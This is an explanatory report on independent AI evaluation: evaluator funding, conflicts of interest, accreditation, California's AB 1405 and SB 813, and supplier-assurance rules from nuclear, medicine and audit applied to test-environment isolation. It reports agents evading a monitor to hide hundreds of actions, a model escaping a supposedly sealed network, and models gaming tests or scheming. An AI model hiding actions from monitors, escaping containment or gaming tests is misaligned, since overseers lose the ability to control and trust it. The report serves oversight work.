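The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. OpenAI will show Apollo its monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged, but an absence of flags is weak evidence if agents can evade the monitor. The summer pilot revealed a way for them to hide hundreds of actions. To check the third claim properly, Apollo would need to search unflagged records of internal use, and preferably confirm for itself that OpenAI fixed the flaw. Even then, Apollo could not fully prove the claim, though a single counterexample would refute it.

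A list of claims also limits what an assessment can find. None of Apollo's four claims covers how quickly staff respond to an alarm or whether managers listen when employees raise concerns. An evaluator often learns about such problems from a chance remark or an old message thread. Von Arx said of interviewing employees, "They help you find your blind spots." Apollo can test its four claims well with carefully chosen access, but it would need something closer to an employee's access to discover which claims are missing from the list.

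## Independence and accreditation of evaluators

Even with the same access as a developer's employees, an evaluator can soften its findings to please the developer or miss a flaw because its staff lack the necessary skill. People who see only the finished report can rarely detect either problem. Independence rules are meant to keep evaluators from softening their findings, and accreditation is meant to ensure that their staff are skilled enough to find flaws.

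### How a finding becomes biased

OpenAI's rule that payment never depends on the result protects an evaluator's fee for the current test but not its chance of future contracts. Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $400,000 per test and orders two tests a year. If a harsh first report ends the relationship, the evaluator loses the other nine contracts, worth $3.6 million, that it would have had over five years.

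An evaluator's wish to please a developer can affect a report even if nobody lies, because evaluators decide which tests to run, when to stop and how to word the conclusion. METR published all three of its time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, but an evaluator who wanted to please OpenAI could have published only the one that suited the company best.

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warn that many evaluators are small enough to become dependent on a single AI company. They add that some testers come from AI companies and usually can't sell their shares for a while, so they may own part of the company they are testing. Other testers may hope to work there later. Koivula and Tlaie cite research on financial auditing in which similar incentives systematically biased findings in management's favour.

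Free access can also make an evaluator dependent on a developer. The donated METR credits that a thief used up in March were worth about $600,000. An evaluator could buy such credits, but only the developer can provide access to an unreleased model, so even an evaluator that takes no money has something to lose if the developer stops cooperating.

Embedded evaluators may also come to like the people they assess. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, quotes Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, who calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, makes the same point about auditors who are given desks and badges and join the Friday drinks. But he also argues that auditors need access to people more than to documents,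 and that access makes friendships hard to avoid.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how much it matters who pays an evaluator comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state requires some polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions and reports to the state regulator. Before an experiment on these audits, each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

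*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year trial with 473 plants. The researchers randomly chose 233 plants for a new auditing system and left the rest under the old one. In the new system, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them from a central pool, at a flat rate that covered the cost of honest measurement. Independent engineers then did back-checks, repeating a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

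Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine soot and dust), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

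Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one. This suggests that incentives, not a lack of skill or equipment, caused the less honest reporting under the old system. The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced most of them together.

There is no comparable evidence that AI evaluators fake results, and METR, UK AISI and Apollo have all published findings that developers would probably have preferred to avoid. The experiment is still relevant because AI developers usually choose their own evaluators, as the plants did. The table shows how each change might work for AI.

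| Change in Gujarat | Possible version for AI | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | An outside body draws the evaluator from a qualified list | The field is tiny and specialised, so a list for biology might have two names on it |
| Central payment | Developers pay into a fund that pays evaluators | Someone has to make developers contribute |
| Back-checks | A second team reruns a random sample of the tests | The second team needs the same access |
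| Pay for accuracy | A bonus for finding flaws that someone planted in a copy of the model | Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones |

Back-checks would probably be the easiest to adopt. If an evaluator reports 50 test results and 5 of them are wrong in the developer's favour, a second team that reruns 10 at random has a 69% chance of picking at least one of the 5. That should deter an evaluator that cares about its reputation, at a fifth of the cost of rerunning every test. However, two honest teams can disagree about whether a model schemed, so a back-check of that result would be less conclusive than a second measurement of a chimney's emissions.

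Paying evaluators centrally would still leave developers in control of access. An AI developer can punish an honest evaluator by withholding its next model, unless a law or contract prevents it, whereas a plant in Gujarat couldn't punish an honest auditor by denying access to its chimney the following year. Payment reform would therefore work much better alongside a guaranteed right of access.

### Enron and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

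Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and about $27 million from other work, including consulting. Koivula and Tlaie argue that Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it didn't want to upset a valuable client. Congress found this explanation persuasive enough to change the law, although a single scandal can't prove that the fees caused the failure.

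The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 left companies paying for their own audits but restricted the relationship in several ways:

- An audit firm can't sell an audited company certain other services, such as bookkeeping, designing its financial systems or running its internal audit.
- A committee of independent directors, not management, hires, pays and oversees the auditor.
- The partners who lead and review the audit must rotate off after five years.
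- A firm can't audit a company if one of its top executives worked on that audit for the firm within the past year.

The restriction on other services would matter for Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator. In December 2025, the two companies announced a joint business group to help large firms adopt Claude and said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on it. Accenture would profit if companies trust Claude, though this doesn't mean its evaluators will be lenient. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter would rule out an evaluator with other significant business of this kind.

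The rule on independent directors would be the easiest for AI companies to adopt. The staff who negotiate with evaluators may work closely with those who want to release the model. If a board committee of independent directors hired the evaluator instead, a harsh report would at least not anger the people who decide on the next contract.

Koivula and Tlaie want evaluators to rotate after a set period, as auditors of companies listed in the UK must. New people can notice what others have stopped seeing, and outsiders found new flaws in OpenAI's monitoring within three weeks. But rotation is harder in such a small field because there may be nobody equally qualified to replace an evaluator, and a new one can spend much of its first assessment learning the company's systems. Rotating individual staff within the same evaluator, as Sarbanes-Oxley requires of audit firms, would lose less of that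 knowledge.

### Who funds AI evaluators in 2026

METR refuses payment from developers for its evaluations and runs on donations. In October 2024, it announced about $17 million in funding through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic programme housed at TED. OpenAI pays for the computing for the Transluce and Apollo pilots. Commercial firms such as Irregular and Accenture depend on customers, and taxpayers fund the government institutes.

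These arrangements carry different risks, so a statement that an evaluator is "independent" needs more detail. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a definition for future regulation, according to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for California legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. An independent evaluator would have no financial interest in the developer, and its reviewers would have no major conflicts of interest. That wording leaves unclear whether a series of paid contracts counts as a financial interest.

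Disclosing financial relationships would help readers judge an evaluator's independence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes such disclosure, along with cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction. It also proposes standard terms of engagement, so that a company can't shop around for a favourable auditor. Several of the paper's contributors work for evaluators that could gain from mandatory audits, but these proposals would mostly constrain evaluators.

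An evaluator could disclose most of this in one paragraph of each report. It would state who paid for the work, what share of the evaluator's income came from the developer, the value of any free access, and whether anyone on the team owns shares in the developer or recently worked there.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three employees

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. At least two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the main technical contact for METR.

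OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. The newspaper's unnamed sources said the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. On 9 October, OpenAI added that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described publicly. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said the decision was unrelated to raising safety concerns and that it had never fired anyone for doing so. It gave no details of the breach because it generally keeps employment matters private.

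The employees dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, but didn't specify what he had said or when, and put nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believes OpenAI actually fired him for warning for months that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. His post appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni wrote that OpenAI said he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denies sharing any and called the dismissals pretextual, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Wang wrote that the message to remaining staff was that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups.

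The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI may have found a serious violation that it can't describe without exposing confidential information. Or the employees may be right that the company used a minor or invented violation as an excuse.

The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from working with METR. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR the following month, although the agreement was narrower than METR had wanted.

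The dismissals could make future evaluations less informative, whoever is right. An engineer who doesn't know why her colleagues were dismissed can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe, and the easiest response is to say less. Without discussing the three cases, OpenAI could reduce this problem by publishing rules on what staff may tell an evaluator, who can approve exceptions, and how an employee can appeal. Evaluators could then cite those rules when they ask for an interview.

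### Four ways to pay

The person who chooses the evaluator often matters as much as the person who pays. The table compares the usual arrangements.

| Source of money | Who usually chooses the evaluator | Main advantage | Main risk to independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Developer | Money is available now and grows with the work | Fear of losing the next contract |
| Levy or pooled fund | The fund | No evaluator depends on pleasing one company | Companies may influence the fund or stop contributing |
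| Government | A public agency | The evaluator has no customers to please | Political pressure and budget cuts |
| Philanthropy | The evaluator and its donors | The evaluator can refuse a developer's terms | Donors may have strong views or own shares in a developer |

Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund to which each AI company would contribute perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. In 2025 that would have been roughly $10 million to $50 million for each of the top companies, an amount they compare to the audit fees of large American corporations. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the evaluators and pay them.

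Koivula and Tlaie take their model from German boiler inspection. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865 and killed one person, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first TÜV, a type of German inspection organisation that now also checks cars and medical devices. Because the association insured the boilers, its members presumably had a financial reason to want honest inspections. A fund for AI evaluations would not create that incentive unless the companies also shared the cost of each other's accidents, and Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge that AI's potential harms are hard to insure.

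One proposal is for the Frontier Model Forum to provide the initial money for an evaluation fund. This is practical, but the Forum is an industry body that a company could leave if it disliked the fund's choices. A levy set by law would be safer, because a developer could not reduce its payment after a bad report.

Government funding doesn't guarantee evaluators enough time or access. UK AISI, for example, had only three working days with Opus 4.6. Philanthropy has filled much of the funding gap, but Koivula and Tlaie call it unpredictable and too small. A levy would suit routine evaluations best, with some philanthropic and government funding for evaluators who want to investigate risks the levy fund's managers have overlooked.

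### How accreditation works

An evaluator can be independent and still be bad at testing. In other industries, accreditation lets customers rely on a laboratory without judging its skill themselves. Laboratories that test drinking water or measure radiation, for example, usually seek accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for testing and calibration laboratories.

The standard requires competent staff, suitable facilities, valid methods, estimates of measurement uncertainty, and records good enough for someone to repeat the work. Laboratories must also identify exactly what they tested and manage threats to their impartiality. Many of these requirements correspond to gaps in AI evaluation, such as reports that omit the number of runs or don't make clear which checkpoint the evaluator tested.

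Suppose the evaluator that ran a model against a simulated company network 100 times wants accreditation. It applies to an accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, and names a scope, for example "network intrusion tests of AI agents using method 4.2". The scope matters because accreditation for this test would not show whether the evaluator can test for biological risks or scheming.

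Assessors then read the evaluator's procedures and past records, interview its staff and watch them run the test. They might ask to see how the staff confirm that the network is offline, or give two testers the same transcript to check whether both count the same break-ins. The evaluator must correct any failings before people who took no part in the assessment decide whether to accredit it.

The accreditation body regularly checks that the evaluator still meets the requirements. Under ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies, it must assess a sample of the accredited scope at least every two years, and a full accreditation cycle can last no more than five years. If the evaluator falls short, the body can suspend the accreditation, narrow its scope or withdraw it.

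ISO/IEC 17011 requires accreditation bodies to be impartial and forbids them to offer the services they accredit. These rules are necessary because laboratories pay for their own accreditation, which gives accreditation bodies the same kind of conflict of interest that laboratories have with paying clients. Accreditation bodies also examine one another under international agreements.

Accreditation might have exposed the fault in Irregular's test environment. ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to control and record conditions that could affect its results. An open internet connection is such a condition when testing whether a model can break into a sealed network. But assessors examine only a sample of a laboratory's work, so they could have examined a different scenario. Accreditation would make a connection test more likely, but the test would still be necessary.

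ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify a company's AI management system under another standard, ISO/IEC 42001. A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and reviews a company uses to handle AI risks. An auditor from such a body might check that each release needs someone's approval and that the company records it. The certificate doesn't show that anyone competently tested the model.

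### California's two laws

In September 2026, California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors, AB 1405 and SB 813. The state's Government Operations Agency will administer both. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduce the texts.

| | AB 1405 | SB 813 |
|---|---|---|
| What it creates | A public registry of AI auditors | A state designation, "independent verification organization" (IVO) |
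| Deadline | Registry by 1 January 2029 | Application rules and criteria by 1 January 2028 |
| Who needs it | Anyone who offers, sells or conducts a covered audit | Nobody, since applying is voluntary |
| Check on skill | Auditors file their procedures and credentials, and must assign competent staff | The agency considers the applicant's expertise, staff and methods |
| Payment by the audited company | Allowed if reasonable | Allowed at market rates, if it doesn't depend on the result |
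| How an auditor loses its status | Removal, after notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem | Suspension or termination, under procedures the agency must write |

AB 1405 is stricter about conflicts of interest. It bars auditors from auditing their own work and from taking an audit if they have an interest or relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Someone who recently worked for the audited company must wait 12 months before auditing anything they had a major part in there. Reports must describe the audit's limits, including any material gaps in evidence or access, and auditors must keep their supporting documents for at least ten years.

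The law does less to restrict auditors who go to work for a company they audited than people who move the other way. Audit staff can't seek or accept a job with the company during the audit, but they can take one the day after it ends. An earlier version of the bill would have made them wait 12 months. Dropping the wait removed a useful protection, because an auditor who hopes for a job offer next month has nearly as much reason to be lenient as one who is already negotiating.

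AB 1405 also protects an auditor's employees who report their own firm's violations to the state. It has no similar protection for a developer's employees who speak to an auditor, so it would not directly address the fears that followed the OpenAI dismissals.

Many safety evaluations may fall outside AB 1405, which covers audits of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. California already requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so an audit of whether a developer did so would probably count. A measurement of how well a model hacks probably would not, unless it formed part of such an audit. An embedded evaluator who checks a developer's monitoring might or might not be covered, and it would be good for the agency to clarify this before 2029.

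Neither law amounts to full accreditation. Registration under AB 1405 resembles a business licence, because the agency publishes the information auditors submit and can investigate complaints, but doesn't have to assess auditors' skill before registering them. SB 813 comes closer, since the agency must set criteria and designate only auditors with demonstrated expertise. But applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the law doesn't require anyone to watch them work. The agency could add witnessed assessments in its detailed rules, which must align with existing audit standards where practicable.

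SB 813 creates a list of approved AI evaluators that companies may use, but it doesn't require any company to undergo an evaluation. The office of Senator McNerney, the law's author, nevertheless said the law establishes independent evaluations of AI.

According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version of the bill would have required courts to presume that a developer whose certified model injured someone had taken reasonable care, unless the victim showed otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but doesn't decide it. This is an improvement, because the presumption would have made a lenient certifier extremely valuable to developers years before anyone could tell which certifiers were lenient.

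### Whether to accredit evaluators now

Developers' recent pledges will probably create more demand for evaluators than existing organisations can meet. New firms will enter the field, and customers and regulators will struggle to tell which are good. Accreditation could help them, and the threat of losing it would give evaluators a reason to maintain their standards. Accreditation could also make evaluators write down procedures that they now keep in their heads or in chat messages.

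The usual objection to accreditation is that there are no agreed standards for judging evaluators' work. Citizen Portal reported that Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called an earlier version of AB 1405 "premature" because AI auditing lacked objective standards. She warned that a registry without such standards would lead to questionable audits and create distrust. Krywko likewise reports that there is no standard for a rigorous audit of frontier AI.

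ISO/IEC 17025 partly addresses this objection because it lets a laboratory use its own method if the laboratory validates it. A water laboratory can validate a method by adding a known amount of lead to a sample and checking the reading. The nearest equivalent for AI is to check whether a method finds flaws deliberately planted in a model. That may work for backdoors, but nobody has shown that a planted tendency to scheme resembles a natural one. Methods also become outdated quickly. If Fable 5.2 really can game tests that its predecessor couldn't, an accredited method could become unreliable long before the assessors' next visit.

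Accreditation could also shut out small evaluators. In 2025, the agency estimated that running an earlier version of AB 1405's programme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). If fees covered all of that, 50 registered auditors would each pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year, while 1,000 would each pay $5,000 to $10,000. Fees may be nearer the lower figures because the law covers many kinds of AI auditors besides those who test frontier models, and the agency may charge less than its full costs. Even if fees were low, a nonprofit with a dozen staff would have to spend time on paperwork instead of testing.

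Large accounting firms could more easily meet AB 1405's independence and reporting rules, because the bill lets licensed accountants satisfy them largely by following their profession's existing standards. Accountants know how to document an audit but may not know how to elicit dangerous abilities from a model. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, which would be difficult for an accounting firm and nearly impossible for a small nonprofit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that evaluators form consortia to fill gaps in expertise.

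Brundage and colleagues also propose tiered accreditation with endorsements for particular specialities. This would let accreditation begin with tasks that assessors already know how to check, such as isolating a test environment, protecting a developer's secrets, identifying the tested version and keeping complete records. For example, an accreditation body could check isolation this year by watching an evaluator try to reach outside addresses from its test machines. Accreditation for scheming tests could wait until there is a credible way to measure how often those tests work. To keep small evaluators in the field, a public fund could pay their accreditation fees, and several of them could share one accredited test environment.

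## Accepting a supplier's word in nuclear power, medicines and financial audit

A nuclear plant buys thousands of parts, a drug maker buys ingredients in bulk, and an auditor often needs figures from a client's payroll firm. None of them can repeat all of their suppliers' work, so regulations and professional standards set out which supplier statements they may accept and what they must still check.

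An AI developer that relies on an evaluator's test environment faces a similar choice. The claim "The test environment has no internet access" is a good test case for the older rules because it is simple and proved false at Irregular in 2026.

### Buying parts for a nuclear plant

US nuclear operators must follow the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix B to Part 50*, which sets 18 criteria for quality assurance. Under the first, an operator may delegate quality assurance work to contractors or consultants but "shall retain responsibility" for the programme.

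Criterion VII requires the operator to have ways of ensuring that whatever it buys matches the order, such as vetting suppliers, collecting objective evidence from them, inspecting their factories and examining deliveries. Before anyone installs or uses materials or equipment, documents showing that they match the order must be at the plant. The operator, or someone it appoints, must also keep assessing how well suppliers control quality, at intervals that suit the importance, complexity and quantity of what they supply.

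If a similar rule had applied to Anthropic's hacking tests, the company would have needed evidence of isolation on file before the first run.

Many manufacturers don't run a quality programme that meets Appendix B. A company that makes electrical relays mainly for lifts and factories has little reason to set one up for a few nuclear customers. An operator can still use its relays after commercial-grade dedication, which is defined in the current wording of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) Part 21 rule (eCFR, *Definitions*). Dedication provides reasonable assurance that a commercial item will perform its safety function, and the item then counts as equivalent to one made under Appendix B. The operator, the manufacturer or a third party can carry out the dedication, but whoever does so must keep auditable records and report defects.

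The process depends on the item's critical characteristics, which are the features of its design, material and performance that someone must verify to have that assurance. For a relay that starts an emergency cooling pump, these might include how fast its contacts close and whether they still close when the voltage drops or the ground shakes. A relay with the right part number can still be faulty, and under NRC guidance, identifying details like this are not necessarily critical characteristics.

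Buyers don't always know how an item works inside. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, describes some items as essentially a "black box" that the buyer must research or reverse-engineer. The NRC considers a failure modes and effects analysis effective when design information is incomplete. In this analysis, the buyer lists the ways the item could fail, works out what each failure would do, and uses the list to decide what to check.

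### Four ways to check a part

The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Guidelines for the Use of Accreditation in Lieu of Commercial Grade Surveys* (2020) list four acceptable methods of verifying critical characteristics. In a special test or inspection, the buyer tests the relay, for instance by lowering the voltage and timing the contacts. In a commercial-grade survey, the buyer visits the supplier and examines how it controls the critical characteristics. In source verification, the buyer watches the supplier make or test the relays for this order, and can set hold points at which work stops until the buyer's representative agrees to continue. The fourth method relies on the past performance of the item or its supplier.

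Part 21's definition of dedication calls for inspections, tests or analyses after delivery, and treats surveys, factory visits and historical records as supplements to use where necessary. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, nevertheless says surveys are widely accepted as the most practical method for laboratories with well-documented programmes. Relying on surveys is reasonable for a service, because a buyer can test a relay on arrival but can check a laboratory's measurement only by repeating it.

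A survey has to be specific to be useful. According to Diaz-Castillo, in *NRC's Updated Recognition of the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) Accreditation Process*, the buyer's report must document the supplier's control over the critical characteristics the buyer has identified.

Operators have sometimes followed these rules badly. In 1991, the NRC's *Licensee Commercial-Grade Procurement and Dedication Programs* reported that inspectors had found operators leaving key activities out of dedication. In its inspection manual, the NRC still instructs inspectors to review how operators buy and dedicate parts. So in nuclear power the regulator also checks the buyer, whereas an AI developer that accepts an evaluator's word too easily may discover its mistake only when something goes wrong.

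### When accreditation can replace a visit

Every nuclear buyer used to survey the same laboratories separately, which wasted a lot of effort. The NRC began accepting accreditation in place of these surveys for some calibration services, and in 2015 it extended this to testing and to laboratories abroad. It approved the current version of the industry's method, NEI 14-05A, in November 2020.

The industry did not simply assume that accreditation was good enough. Its representatives watched accreditation bodies assess laboratories, observed those bodies examining one another, and compared the process with their own surveys. They concluded that the two were essentially equivalent, but added several conditions:

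- The laboratory holds ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation from a body that belongs to the international mutual recognition arrangement.
- The accredited scope covers the test the buyer needs, including the method and the measurement uncertainty.
- The accreditation body has assessed the laboratory on site within the past 48 months.
- The laboratory does the work itself, without subcontracting, and tells the buyer about anything that threatens its ability to maintain its accredited scope.
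- When the results arrive, the buyer confirms that the laboratory has certified that it worked within its accredited scope, and that the results meet the order.

The NRC added the conditions on site visits and subcontracting in 2020. Accreditation bodies had begun to assess laboratories remotely during the pandemic, and two remote assessments in a row would have made accreditation a weaker substitute for a survey, which requires a visit.

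Accreditation replaces only the survey. The buyer still has to identify the safety function, the ways the service could fail and the critical characteristics. The buyer also can't substitute accreditation for the survey when the service is non-destructive examination, such as checking a weld for cracks without cutting it open, because accreditation may not cover the special qualifications that nuclear work requires of examiners. AI evaluation has a similar problem, since a general accreditation for software testing would be weak evidence that someone can contain an AI agent.

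The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Reports Concerning the Revised Basis for QA Programs* makes an exception for recognised national metrology institutes, the bodies that maintain a country's measurement standards. Operators can buy calibration services from them without an audit or a survey because the NRC considers them "organizations with proven abilities and disciplines". The buyer must still specify what it needs and inspect what it receives. Government AI institutes have a weaker case for the same treatment, because they are only a few years old and UK AISI had a serious incident of its own in July.

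US nuclear rules may soon become more flexible. In July 2026, the NRC (2026) proposed an optional alternative to Appendix B. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the alternative, Appendix T, would base quality requirements on how much each component matters to safety and let the agency remove oversight of suppliers where appropriate. The agency aimed to consider a final version around the end of 2026 or early 2027.

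The NRC has also finalised a rule that lets commercial licence applicants reuse test data from reactor projects run by the Departments of Energy and Defense. Some commenters feared that this would weaken the NRC's own reviews. The agency replied that nothing in the rule allows it to skip an independent review, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The same approach would suit AI, because one body can reuse another's test results without adopting its conclusion that the product is safe.

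### Certificates of analysis for medicines

Drug makers often buy ingredients with a certificate of analysis, on which the supplier reports its own test results for the batch. Under the US regulation 21 CFR 211.84, a maker may accept the supplier's results for purity, strength and quality only if it establishes that the supplier's analyses are reliable by validating the results at appropriate intervals. The maker must also run at least one test of its own to confirm what the ingredient is. Nobody may use a batch until the maker's quality control unit releases it.

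Suppose a supplier certifies that its glycerin is 99.7% pure. A drug maker might run an identity test on every batch and send one batch in 20 for full analysis. If its own results stay near 99.7%, the maker has some reason to trust the certificates. If one result is 96%, the maker should stop relying on them and recheck earlier batches.

A mass poisoning in Panama shows why a drug maker needs to test its ingredients itself. In 2006, a government laboratory made cold medicine with what it thought was glycerin, a harmless sweet syrup. The barrels contained diethylene glycol, a cheaper industrial chemical that looks much the same and destroys the kidneys. Dozens of people died. The New York Times later traced the shipment from China to Panama through traders in Beijing and Barcelona. None of the trading companies had tested it, and someone had removed the manufacturer's name from its certificate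 of purity.

The US rule didn't apply in Panama, but an identity test specific enough to distinguish the two liquids would have exposed the substitution. The US Pharmacopeia, which publishes standard tests for drugs, later added a check for diethylene glycol to the identity testing for glycerin, so a maker has to test for the most likely poison as well as for the ingredient it ordered.

### Reports on a service organisation's controls

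Financial auditors rely more heavily on other people's checks. Suppose a company pays its employees through an outside payroll firm. The company's auditor has to judge whether the wage bill in the accounts is right, but the payroll firm has hundreds of clients and can't host a separate audit team for each one. So the payroll firm hires one auditor to examine its controls and write a report that all its clients' auditors can use.

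These reports come in two types. A Type 1 report gives an opinion on whether the payroll firm has described its controls fairly and designed them suitably as of a particular date. For example, it might confirm that on 30 June the firm had a rule that two people must approve any change to an employee's salary. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period. Its author might sample 40 salary changes made between January and September and find that 39 of them had been approved by two people. The report describes such tests and their results, including any exceptions.

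A Type 1 report can help the company's auditor understand the payroll firm's system, but it provides no evidence that anyone followed the rule. The auditor needs to get that evidence from a Type 2 report or from tests of the controls.

Before the auditor relies on the Type 2 report, International Standard on Auditing 402 requires them to be satisfied that its author is competent and independent of the payroll firm. The auditor must also judge whether the tests are relevant to the accounts and cover an adequate period. If the period covered ends in September and the company's financial year ends in December, the auditor may need further evidence for the last three months.

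The report's conclusions may also depend on controls that the client runs itself. For example, the payroll firm might expect the company to notify it when employees leave. If the company forgets, former employees can keep getting paid even though the payroll firm's controls work perfectly. When such a control matters to the accounts, the auditor has to check that the company has it in place, and test it before relying on it.

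The auditor remains responsible for the opinion on the accounts. When that opinion is clean, the standard normally bars the auditor from mentioning the other auditor's work. If a law requires the mention, the auditor must add that it doesn't reduce the auditor's own responsibility for the opinion.

### What the rules have in common

In all three fields, responsibility stays with whoever relies on the statement. A supplier's paperwork doesn't excuse a nuclear operator for a failed relay or a drug maker for a poisoned syrup. Reliance also usually depends on repeated checks, such as on-site assessments, validation of a supplier's results or a new Type 2 report. The exemption for metrology institutes shows that a very strong record can replace some of these checks, but the buyer must still inspect what arrives.

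The fields differ on how much the relying party must test for itself. A drug maker must always confirm the identity of its ingredients. A nuclear operator can leave dedication to a third party, and a financial auditor may never visit the payroll firm if a good Type 2 report covers the right controls and period. The stricter rule for medicines makes sense because an identity test takes little effort and the wrong ingredient can kill people. By that reasoning, an AI developer should do a check itself whenever the check takes little effort and a false assurance could do serious harm, as with testing whether a sealed environment can reach the internet.

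### Applying the rules to "no internet access"

A nuclear buyer would first ask what the isolation is for, which is to stop the model from affecting anything outside the test. A failure analysis would then turn "no internet access" into characteristics that someone can check:

- No machine the model can control is able to open a connection to an outside address, by any protocol.
- Requests to look up web addresses can't carry data out.
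- The services the environment needs, such as the link to the model, can't pass other traffic on.
- Nobody, including the model, can change these settings during a run without setting off an alert.

The table applies each method to these characteristics. The dates are hypothetical.

| Method | What it would involve | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test after delivery | The developer tries several routes to the internet from every machine in the finished environment and keeps the logs | A route nobody tried, or a later change |
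| Survey | The developer visits the evaluator and examines how it builds environments and checks their settings | A fault in an environment outside the sample |
| Source verification | A developer's engineer watches the evaluator build this environment, and the run can't start until the engineer agrees | A setting the engineer overlooks |
| Performance record | The developer relies on the evaluator's history of sealed tests | Past leaks that nobody noticed |
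| Accreditation | The developer confirms that the evaluator's accredited scope covers isolating AI agents and that the last site visit was recent | A fault that arose after the visit |
| Certificate plus identity test | The evaluator supplies full results for every environment, and the developer runs one connection test of its own and sometimes repeats them all | A route that the developer's single test doesn't cover, if the certificate is wrong |
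| Type 1 report | An independent auditor confirms that the network design on 1 March would block outside traffic | Whether anyone followed the design |
| Type 2 report | The auditor samples environments built from January to June and checks that the blocks worked | Environments outside the sample, and anything built in July |

The performance record would be the worst basis for this claim. If every environment were open to the internet and a model attacked a stranger in 1 of every 10,000 runs, the upper limit of the rate Irregular gave, there would still be a 61% chance that an evaluator's 5,000 past runs included no attacks. The record would be useful only if someone had monitored network traffic during those runs.

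Surveys and Type 2 reports do better, but they depend on sampling. If an evaluator has 50 scenarios and one is open, a reviewer who examines 10 at random has a 20% chance of picking the open one. Irregular traced its problem to a single scenario, so a competent reviewer could easily have visited the firm and found nothing wrong.

The rule for medicines fits this claim best. The evaluator would certify each environment, and the developer would run a connection test in each one before use and occasionally repeat the evaluator's full checks. A script could probably run the connection test in minutes. A hold point, as used in nuclear power, could also prevent the run from starting until the developer has the log.

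The developer would need to choose that test as carefully as a drug maker chooses an identity test. The test should at least try to load a web page and look up an outside address, since a model is likely to use those routes first. Just "pinging" an outside machine, which means sending it a short message and waiting for a reply, isn't enough. Many networks block pings but let web traffic through, so a failed ping doesn't prove isolation.

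One lesson from financial audit is that each side may wrongly assume the other is handling a task. For example, some AI models have a web-search tool that runs on the developer's servers. Even if an evaluator completely isolates its own machines, the model could still reach the internet through this tool unless the developer turns it off. The written description of the environment should list such tasks and specify who confirms they are done.

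### Where the comparison fails

A relay design can stay the same for years, and NRC guidance requires a completed and accepted design before dedication begins. AI evaluators, by contrast, often test a checkpoint while the developer is still training the model, and test environments also change quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that the conclusion of an AI audit can become misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to state their assumptions and lapse automatically when those no longer hold. An isolation certificate would therefore cover one exact configuration and expire as soon as anyone changed it. The 48-month limit on laboratory assessments would be far too long for AI, since an assessment that old would predate GPT-4.

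Engineers also know a good deal about how relays fail, and a relay doesn't search for new ways to fail. But a model trying to complete a hacking task may find a route to the internet that the list of checks doesn't cover. A more capable model may find one that its predecessor missed, so an environment that contained one model may not contain the next. Evaluators therefore need to monitor the environment during a run as well as test it beforehand, even if it passed every check.

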